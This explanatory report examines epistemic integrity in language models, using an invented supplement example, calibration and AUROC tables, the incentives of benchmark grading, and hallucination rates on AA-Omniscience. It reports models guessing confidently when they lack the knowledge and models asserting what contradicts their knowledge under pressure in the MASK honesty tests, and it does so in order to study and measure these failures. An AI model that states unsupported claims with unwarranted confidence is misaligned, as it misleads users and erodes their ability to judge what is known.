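# Epistemic integrity in AI systems: preserving users' ability to judge what is known and how well supported it is

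## What epistemic integrity means for a deployed language model

An AI system has epistemic integrity if it lets its users judge what is known and how well the evidence supports it. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and the grounds for it. This property is different from accuracy, so a system can make mistakes and still have it, or answer most questions correctly without it. Along with an answer, the system should give users enough information to tell where a claim comes from, how uncertain it is, and whether anyone has established it or it only sounds likely.

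Nobody has the time or means to master every subject, so people cannot check most of what they believe for themselves and depend on scientists, journalists and other specialists. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research build on this familiar philosophical point in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). People now also depend on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers note that these models rival search engines as a way of finding things out, and they cite an estimate that AI generates about 9% of published US news articles in whole or in part. How far people can reasonably rely on the models depends partly on how often the models are right and partly on whether readers can tell well-supported answers from weak ones.

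### How a language model produces an answer

A language model continues text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the tokens so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A three-paragraph answer takes several hundred such steps. Many current models write out their working before the answer, in what is called a reasoning trace. Depending on the product, the user sees all of the trace, a summary or nothing.

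The probabilities come from training. Developers have the model predict text from a very large collection, and after each prediction they adjust its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. They then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Marchal and colleagues explain that during the initial training on text, a model stores a vast amount of information about the world in its parameters, which users can retrieve by asking questions. This information is usually called parametric knowledge.

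A language model has "knowledge" only in a loose sense, because it doesn't keep a list of statements with their sources. The same process produces sentences that repeat a real clinical finding and sentences that only resemble one, in equally fluent prose. False or unsupported content that a model presents as fact is called hallucination. Token probabilities do not reliably reveal it, because they measure how likely a word is at that point in the text. A model may spread its probability over five wordings of one true answer, or put nearly all of it on a common misconception.

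With retrieval, a search component looks for documents relevant to the question, on the web or in a company's files, and puts passages from them into the model's input before it answers. The model can then draw on material that is newer or more specialised than its training data, and the user has sources to open and read. But the model still composes every sentence, so it can misread a passage, rely on the wrong one, or add something that none of them contains.

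### A supplement and two trials

Take an invented case. A user asks a chatbot whether a certain supplement improves sleep. The whole scientific record consists of two trials. In a small one, people with insomnia slept better on the supplement than on a placebo. In a larger one, healthy adults slept no better with it than without it. (Neither the supplement nor the trials exist.)

The two results do not contradict each other, since the researchers studied different groups of people. The supplement may help people with insomnia, but the evidence for this is one small trial that nobody has repeated. The larger trial gives healthy sleepers no reason to expect a benefit. Nobody has tested the supplement on healthy people going through a bad month.

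A chatbot might reply, "Yes, research shows that this supplement improves sleep", and with retrieval it might attach a link to the small trial. Or it might reply that studies disagree and that the user should ask a doctor. The first reply omits that the trial was small and that its participants were healthy adults. The second expresses doubt in the wrong place, because it tells a reader with insomnia nothing about the one result that concerns them. A better reply would take three sentences to mention both trials, who took part in each, and what remains untested. It is the only one of these replies that would let the user work out how much to believe.

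### The definition and its three conditions

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article published in July 2026, Kasneci and Kasneci of the Technical University of Munich define epistemic integrity as something that users need. They ask whether the people and institutions that rely on a system can still tell what is known, how strong the support for it is and "how much confidence is warranted". Epistemic integrity is one of five layers in their scheme for the risks of deployed AI. The others concern control over a system's actions, safety over long periods of use, organisations' ability to oversee the system, and the state of the wider information environment.

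Epistemic integrity on this account includes factual accuracy, but the system must also represent evidence faithfully and keep uncertainty visible. A chatbot that cites the insomnia trial for the claim that the supplement "improves sleep" misrepresents the evidence, because the trial studied only people with insomnia and the claim covers everyone. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "legitimacy laundering" for borrowing a document's authority to support a conclusion it does not justify. To keep uncertainty visible, the chatbot must tell the reader how small the positive trial was at the point where the answer relies on it.

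The remaining condition is that the workflow keeps supported conclusions separate from output that only sounds plausible. Suppose the chatbot adds that the supplement has a calming effect and so should also help healthy people on stressful nights. This guess is reasonable and might be true, but no trial supports it. If it appears in the same paragraph and tone as the trial results, it looks like another finding. Even if the chatbot labels it as a guess, a colleague may paste the paragraph into a leaflet without the label. The definition covers the leaflet too, because the workflow includes the model, search component, interface and people. A careful model therefore cannot guarantee this separation on its own.

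Kasneci and Kasneci argue that when these conditions erode, the system produces errors and also weakens people's practical capacity to detect and contest them. In the supplement case, if the user is a healthy adult, the flat yes is wrong for her. She could catch and correct the error if the answer included a clue, such as the word "insomnia", the size of the trial, or a link to the other result. Without these details, the wrong answer looks like a right one, so she has no more reason to check it than to check anything else the chatbot tells her.

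The claim also has a longer-term part. Over months of satisfactory use, people and institutions may check less and less, so that their reliance outgrows what anyone has independently verified. Kasneci and Kasneci call this gap calibration debt. An answer is harder to check without its grounds almost by definition, but the idea that people lose the habit or skill of checking is a prediction about behaviour and needs empirical evidence. Kasneci and Kasneci support it with earlier experiments on overreliance but run none of their own. They present the article as an organising framework, with no new benchmark and no estimate of how common the failures are. Marchal and colleagues describe much the same worry as "cognitive deskilling" and "epistemic drift", and they also argue for it without measuring it.

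Under this definition, whether an answer preserves epistemic integrity depends on who reads it. A sleep researcher could reconstruct the state of the evidence from a bare reference to the small trial, but a tired shift worker could not. This makes the definition awkward to apply, because inspecting the model alone cannot show whether users can judge its answers. The indicators that Kasneci and Kasneci propose for this layer therefore measure how often users accept incorrect recommendations and how far their observed reliance exceeds the reliance that an audit would justify.

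### Two narrower uses of the phrase

Other researchers use "epistemic integrity" for a measurable property of a model's output. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) use it to mean a match between how assertive a model's wording is and how certain the model is internally, which they define as the probability it assigns to an output. Researchers estimate this internal certainty, often called intrinsic confidence, from token probabilities, from how much the answers vary when they repeat a question, or with a separate classifier that uses the model's internal states. They usually use the share of repeated answers that agree. Expressed confidence is how sure the answer sounds, ranging from "it is certain that" down to "there is a possibility that". A model shows faithful uncertainty when its expressed confidence matches its intrinsic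 confidence on each answer.

The distinction matters because users see only the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues report that models often write assertively when they are internally unsure, which may lead readers to trust claims they should question. If a model instead hedges an answer it is internally sure of, readers may doubt something correct. The paper's terms are inconsistent, though. The title uses "epistemic integrity" and the body uses "epistemic calibration", which the introduction defines as agreement between wording and internal confidence and a later section defines as agreement between wording and "actual reliability or correctness". A model that flatly states a falsehood it is internally sure of meets the first definition but not the second.

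Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code, uses "epistemic integrity" in a sense closer to everyday honesty. It defines a lapse as an output that contradicts the model's own parametric knowledge. Meta measured lapses with MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to assert something that contradicts its knowledge. A response can be consistent with that knowledge, inconsistent (a lie, in MASK's terms) or evasive. Meta counted evasions as honest. Its main figure, normalised honesty, excludes cases where Meta could not establish the model's knowledge.

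The Code World Model scored 44.8% when the judge, itself a language model, saw only the final response, and 55.5% when the judge also saw the reasoning trace. Two other open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, scored just below 50%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 87%. Meta attributes the gap between the Code World Model's two scores to the trace, which often contained the model's actual knowledge or doubt even when the final answer did not. This bears on the wider definition because a user who saw only the answer would have missed that information. A system prompt that told the model to state what it knows and to work through conflicts between its instructions raised the lower score by 12 points. Meta did not test how the prompt affects the model's other abilities.

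Both of these properties differ from accuracy, and neither gives users everything in the wider definition. Suppose the chatbot's training data held dozens of articles about the insomnia trial and none about the larger one, so that it gave the same unqualified yes each time it was asked, even a hundred times. Its wording would match its intrinsic confidence, as Ghafouri's team require. The answer would also pass a MASK-style honesty test, because it contradicts nothing the model has stored. But it would be wrong about healthy adults and give them no way to notice.

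Even if large new trials later showed that the supplement works for everybody, the flat yes would still have been a bad answer when the chatbot gave it. The chatbot would have said the same thing if those trials had failed, and the user had no way of knowing that she was relying on one small study. By contrast, an answer that sets out both trials and then draws the wrong conclusion from them is inaccurate, but a reader can see where it went wrong and disagree.

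A model that declined every question in MASK would get a perfect score under Meta's counting. That is reasonable for a measure of lying, but the same evasion would leave the person who asked about the supplement with nothing to judge.

### Calibration and discrimination

To say how much confidence an answer deserves, one needs a way of scoring confidence against results. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. In symbols:

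P(correct | confidence p) = p

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a proportion p are correct. For example, if a calibrated model gives two hundred answers with 80% confidence each, about 160 of them are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. It also holds only for the kind of question in that set, so a model may be well calibrated on general knowledge but badly overconfident about medicine.

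A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little help. If it attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but the user learns only its average accuracy, because right and wrong answers get the same score. The model lacks discrimination, which is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table uses made-up figures to compare this model, A, with two others that have the same overall accuracy.

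| Model | Confidence attached to 100 answers | Right answers | Calibrated? | Separates right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 | 60 | Yes | No |
| B | 90% on 50, 30% on 50 | 45 and 15 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 99% on 50, 90% on 50 | 45 and 15 | No | Yes |

Suppose a user has time to check half of the answers. With model B, she checks the fifty answers given 30% confidence and finds 35 of the 40 errors. Model A gives her no basis for choosing which to check, so she picks fifty at random and finds about 20. The two models are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but a user who acts on the stated confidence catches nearly twice as many errors with model B.

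Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A gets 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Models B and C both get about 0.81 because they rank the answers in the same order. Model C is badly overconfident, but someone who knows its record could correct it by reading every 99% as 90% and every 90% as 30%, which would make its scores match model B's. Relabelling can't help model A because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Ghafouri and colleagues mention one attempt at this kind of correction, a standard technique called temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities after training to fit its actual results.

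Even a model with both virtues gives its users only part of what they need. If the chatbot answers the supplement question with "yes, 55% confident", the number may be well calibrated over thousands of health questions, but users can't tell from it whether the doubt comes from the trial's small size or from the difference between people with insomnia and everyone else. A reader with insomnia and a healthy reader should have different degrees of confidence in the answer, so they need the evidence itself as well as the number.

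### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, each publish a document that sets out how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) covers its models except for some built for specialised uses. Anthropic lists high standards of honesty among its central aims. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Mowshowitz breaks that honesty into parts: truthful, calibrated, transparent, forthright, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and autonomy-preserving. He also quotes the company's reasoning that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems say about themselves and the world.

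Several items on that list require more than not lying. In the ordinary sense of the words, a calibrated reply about the supplement would express only as much confidence as two trials support. A forthright reply would bring up the healthy adults even though the user never mentioned them. A reply that preserved her autonomy would leave her able to reach her own conclusion.

OpenAI changed its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The rule on premises would apply when a user asks which dose of the supplement works best for healthy sleepers, since the question assumes that some dose works.

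The current version followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised the guidance around five values, two of which bear on epistemic integrity. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

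It is harder to say how far a model may go in steering someone. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its forecast of her decision as a decision she has already made. The passage is about choices, such as whether to send an angry email, but the principle also applies to beliefs. A chatbot that gave an encouraging yes because the supplement is probably harmless and the details are tedious would be making up the user's mind for her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The supplement question is mildly difficult, because the user asked for a yes or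 a no and the evidence supports neither without qualification.

These documents govern how models behave, but much of what a user sees is outside a model's control. OpenAI lets other companies direct their own applications within limits it sets. One of them could build a health app that cuts every reply to a single line, so even if the model had described both trials carefully, the user would see only "yes". The documents also describe intended behaviour, which models may not match. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution's ideals, and the German news site KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

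## Why models answer when they do not know

Models often guess when they do not know the answer, even though their developers say they want them to admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A user who asked only once would have received a date in the requested format, with no sign of doubt and no conflicting answers to reveal the problem.

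Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace such guesses to two causes. Pretraining, the initial training on text, leads models to make some false statements even if the text contains none. Developers then compare and improve models using tests on which a guess has a better expected score than an admission of ignorance.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Pretraining fits a model to a body of text, so it produces each kind of statement about as often as the text does. To show that this leads to errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, in which a program has to sort true statements from the training text from an equal number of random, plausible-sounding falsehoods. Any language model can be used as the sorter by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors)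 and invalid otherwise.

This sorter can accept a false statement. In that case the model gives the statement a fair amount of probability and will sometimes write it. It can also reject a true statement, which means that the model gives the statement very little probability. If the training text contains many such statements, the probability they should have had must go somewhere else, and most of it goes to falsehoods. Mistakes in sorting therefore become mistakes in writing:

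err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements. The 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the sorting test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

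Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a name to a date, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the sorter does no better than chance, so err_sort is close to one half. The formula then implies that almost every date the model states for such people is false.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are in this position with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of observations that have appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. A birdwatcher who has seen a hundred birds, twenty of them the only one of their species, should expect about one in five of the next birds to be from a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The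 model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears so often, but it may get wrong a birthday that appears in only one obituary, or the dose in a small trial that a single article mentions.

Some errors are not caused by missing facts. DEEPSEEK contains one D, but DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, got the count right by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model for the task, since language models process tokens rather than letters.

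The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but it imitates ordinary text very badly, so its δ is large. Developers continue training models after pretraining, and this later training could teach a model to decline in the same way.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

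Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." The expected score from answering equals the probability of being right, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know." A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has an expected score of about 1/365.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a passable answer that contains a false claim. A developer who tunes a model to score well on these benchmarks is therefore tuning it to guess. This is an argument about incentives, which Kalai and colleagues did not test by training a model under each kind of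 grading. The paper therefore does not show how much less models would guess if the scoring changed.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the deduction is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. (The paper prints a deduction of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip: with 2 points at stake, answering pays from 67% upwards.) A threshold of 0.5 gives a deduction of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. A threshold of zero brings back ordinary grading.

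Model B in the earlier table gave fifty answers with 90% confidence and fifty with 30%, and was right as often as it claimed. The two ways of grading favour opposite behaviour from it:

| What model B does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without a deduction | Score with a deduction of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Answers only when 90% confident | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 30 |

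Specialized hallucination tests already deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues think adding a few more would change little, because a model that gains on one such test and loses on ten ordinary ones still looks worse. They want mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, to adopt confidence thresholds and state them in the instructions, so that one well-behaved model can do best at every level of caution. Otherwise, each developer has to guess how cautious the examiner wants the model to be.

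Giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive. If the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still pays for a guess.

### A benchmark that deducts points for errors

Two months after the paper appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently of their developers, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The company argued, much as the paper had, that grading without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models, and the labs that train them, for attempting every question. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. A language-model agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each has one short,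 exact answer. One question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8; "25" counts as partly right and "28.0" as wrong.

The models work without search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Another language model then grades each reply as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The headline score subtracts errors from right answers:

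index = 100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer thus costs as much as a right one earns, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The hallucination rate leaves out the right answers altogether:

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining or giving a partial one, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. People easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

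In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of 100 questions, it failed to answer 61 correctly and gave wrong answers to about 49 of those. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones. Its hallucination rate was lower because it declined to answer much more often. When it did answer, it was no more reliable than GPT-5, and more than half of the answers from each model were wrong.

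Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set in October 2026 with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public. The new set has 3,000 questions and most models score lower on it, so results from the two versions are not comparable. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting now leads with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. Out of 100 questions, it gets 79 right and about 12 wrong, and it declines or partly answers the other 9. Even the most accurate model on this test therefore gives a wrong answer to about 12 of the 21 questions it misses, a hallucination rate of about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding in the published scores).

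The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one question that it now declines, it would make the same 12 errors among 20 misses instead of 21, and its rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The share of given answers that are wrong, about 13% for Fable 5.2, is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

### Can a model drop its errors and keep its truths?

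Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing mainly to incentives. But a model can decline the right questions only if it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones, an ability called discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can do this well enough. They argue that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts, and that models have improved little at recognizing which facts they lack. They conjecture that this ability may be inherently limited, so that a model could make fewer errors only by also withholding many correct answers.

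Yona and colleagues illustrate the downside with a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They modeled the confidence scores on an earlier study of real models, so right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low, but the two groups overlap heavily. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration could not explain the result. The scores separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

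Raising the confidence threshold removes correct answers along with wrong ones. To bring wrong answers down from 25% of all questions to 5%, the simulated model has to discard 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it goes from 75 correct and 25 wrong to about 36 correct, 5 wrong and 59 declined. About one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. A model whose confidence better separates correct answers from wrong ones discards fewer correct answers, about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and less than 5% at 0.95.

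The conclusion then depends on the AUROC that real models achieve, and Yona and colleagues take their figures from studies of models several generations behind those on sale in late 2026. They cite an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024), a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions (Savage and colleagues, 2025), and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies (Kang and colleagues, 2025).

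Other evidence for the conjecture is less direct. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess their own misconduct. The training worked for deliberate violations but not for hallucinations, and Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot report an error it has no internal trace of. Researchers who disagree think that models hold a usable signal of truth and that current methods are too crude to read it. Yona and colleagues agree that such a signal is worth looking for but doubt that a single one covers every rare fact.

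### The Gemini 4 models as a test

Google's recent models look like a counterexample. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon on version 1.1 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at the high reasoning setting. Carbon also reaches 4% at its medium setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are at 50%. The table gives results per 100 questions, all on version 1.1. Some counts are calculated from the published accuracy, index and hallucination rate, so they may be off by about one.

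| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Argon is almost never wrong, but it leaves half of the questions without a full answer. Finding out how many of those it could have answered correctly would require making it answer everything. The benchmark runs each model once, with one set of instructions, so it allows only rough comparisons. If Argon could answer as many questions correctly as Opus 5.5, it leaves out about 17 of the 65 correct answers it could give, or a quarter. If it could match Fable 5.2, it leaves out 31 of 79, or two fifths. For Carbon, the same comparisons give a tenth and a quarter.

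Those losses are real, but smaller than the simulation would lead one to expect. If Argon separated right answers from wrong ones only as well as the simulated model, then under the distributions that Yona and colleagues used, it would need to be capable of answering roughly 90 of the 100 questions to end up with 48 right answers and only 2 wrong ones. No model has scored above 79. This is a rough check, because real confidence scores need not follow the simulated curves, but it suggests that whatever governs Argon's refusals separates right answers from wrong ones a good deal better than an AUROC of 0.71 implies.

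On the original question set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Accuracy barely changed, from 56% to 55% in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The newer model therefore gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer per 100 questions. Storing more facts cannot be the only reason, because accuracy would then have risen.

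On the same older questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Argon, and 63% and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Per 100 questions, Argon gave about 11 fewer wrong answers than Astra and 13 fewer right ones. The index counts an error as heavily as a right answer, and Argon scored 42 to Astra's 43, so its caution gave it no advantage on that scale.

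So the conjecture holds up in a weaker form. Neither Gemini model has reduced its errors without a tradeoff, and the most accurate model on the current version is not one of the cautious ones. But 52% looks too high as an estimate of what a leading model in late 2026 loses by being cautious, and the Gemini results don't fit well with the claim that models have hardly improved at recognising the limits of their knowledge. These results cover only short factual questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. The supplement question from the previous section has no such answer, and a model could do very well on AA-Omniscience and still misjudge what two small trials support.

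### Changes in grading, and what abstention costs users

Some influential scoring has changed since 2025. The October 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, gives 10% of the total to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. For a model with Argon's scores, an extra guess now raises the total only if the model is more than about 50% sure. The formula works less well for top-scoring models. Because of the property described above, Fable 5.2 would lose a little if it turned a refusal into a correct answer. Artificial Analysis also runs a separate test of legal work in which one serious hallucination reduces a document's score to zero. But HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question exam that also counts toward the Intelligence Index, still rewards only right answers, as its predecessor did when Kalai and colleagues examined it.

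Benchmark results cannot show whether developers have changed how they grade answers during training. Google may have penalised wrong answers when it trained Gemini 4, but a filter or an added instruction could also produce a low hallucination rate. A rate of 50% does not prove that Anthropic and OpenAI kept the old scoring, because even a model that loses one point per error should answer whenever it is 51% sure, and it will then often be wrong.

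Developers also have a commercial reason to be wary of abstention, since people use chatbots to get answers. Yona and colleagues call the loss of valid answers a "utility tax" and think companies are often unwilling to accept it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their index. A model that declined every question would have had a hallucination rate of zero, and its index score, also zero, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

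The value of caution depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Argon, at 67 to 46. With a deduction of 3 points, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon are almost level, scoring between 42 and 44 by the counts in the table. With a deduction of 9, Argon leads with about 29 and Fable 5.2 falls to about −29. The models might behave differently if told about the heavier deductions, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions.

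A 9-point deduction for a wrong answer may be too low for a nurse looking up a dose, but a programmer can run suggested code to see whether it works, so a failed attempt wastes a few seconds. Artificial Analysis similarly considers made-up facts never acceptable but attempts at new software features potentially useful even if they fail. A general-purpose model serves both kinds of user and often cannot distinguish between them. Yona and colleagues suggest that instead of answering flatly or refusing, the model could give a doubtful answer in wording that matches its confidence.

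## Whether a model's wording matches its confidence

To test whether a model's wording matches its confidence, researchers need a number for each. Yona and colleagues set out the usual method, which goes back to a 2024 paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. For intrinsic confidence, they put the same question to the model several more times. A second language model then reads the new answers and counts how many contradict a given sentence of the original one:

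intrinsic confidence = 1 − (answers that contradict the sentence)/(answers sampled)

Only meaning counts, so "1961" and "I think he was born in 1961" agree.

Expressed confidence is the probability a reader would give the sentence from its language alone. A language model usually stands in for the reader. The faithfulness of an answer with n sentences is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers:

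faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |expressed − intrinsic|

Take a three-sentence reply to the supplement question, checked against ten further answers. The figures are invented.

| Sentence | Expressed confidence | Answers that contradict it | Intrinsic confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one trial, people with insomnia slept better on the supplement. | 0.95 | 1 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The trial lasted eight weeks. | 0.95 | 7 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
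| It may also help healthy people. | 0.50 | 4 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The gaps total 0.80 and average about 0.27, so the reply's faithfulness is 0.73. Most of the loss comes from the claim about the trial's length, which the model states flatly here but contradicts in seven of the ten further answers. If it had written "I think the trial lasted eight weeks, but I'm not sure", and a reader read that as 0.40 confidence, the gap would shrink to 0.10 and the score would rise to 0.92. Too much hedging also lowers the score.

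Counting contradictions can miss a detail the model made up, because an answer that omits the detail does not contradict it. If the model invents a length for the trial in one answer and the other ten answers don't mention the length, the invented length gets an intrinsic confidence of 1.

A plain average of faithfulness scores would also overrate a model that has high confidence in nearly every answer and always sounds certain. The standard measure therefore averages scores within bands of intrinsic confidence and weights each band equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5, because it does very well in the top band and very badly in the bottom one. Yona and colleagues report that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and they treat 0.5 as the mark of wording unrelated to confidence. But a model that sounds half-sure of everything scores 0.75, above that typical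 range, because the gap between its wording and its confidence is never more than 0.5 and averages 0.25. Readers can't learn anything about such a model's confidence from its wording, so the bands have to be examined separately to rule this case out.

### An early test on political statements

Ghafouri and colleagues made an early attempt to compare a model's wording with its confidence. They gathered 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and writing about science, and had fourteen coders rate how assertive the texts sounded. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these ratings, and the resulting model predicted them with less than half the error of earlier tools.

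They then used LIAR, a collection of about 12,800 political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. GPT-4 classified statements as true or false, explained each verdict and gave an uncertainty score, which the researchers rescaled to fit results on known cases. Their "internal certainty" therefore comes from a score the model generates when prompted, not from repeated sampling. The certainty scores varied widely, while the assertiveness of the explanations stayed near the middle of the scale. The correlation between the two was 0.3, where 1 means they rank the explanations in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

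In a follow-up survey, 467 Americans each rated the assertiveness of four explanations. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the fine-tuned model's (a correlation of 0.59), so the tool roughly measures how assertive an explanation sounds to people. The tool's scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with the model's certainty, partly because of the survey's design. Each explanation had three versions, because GPT-4o had also rewritten it to sound more assertive and less assertive. The rewriting changed the tone but not the certainty score. Among the versions of medium assertiveness, the correlation was 0.14, which is still weak.

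These correlations compare only rankings, so a model could rank its answers properly and still sound too sure of all of them, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The models are also several generations old, so the study is useful today mainly because it first raised the question.

### What "it is likely" stands for

A model's wording could seem only weakly linked to its confidence because the model uses hedges differently from people. It might, for example, say "perhaps" when it is more confident than a person using the word would be, but always at the same level of confidence. A reader who knew this could still work out how sure the model was. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, May 2026) tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets.

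A phrase's marker internal confidence is the model's average intrinsic confidence over all the sentences in which it uses that phrase, on one dataset. Suppose a model writes "it is likely" in fifty answers to trivia questions, and its average confidence in those sentences, measured by repeated sampling, is 0.85. The marker internal confidence of "it is likely" is then 0.85 for trivia. If it is 0.60 for medical questions, the phrase expresses different levels of confidence in the two subjects, even within one model.

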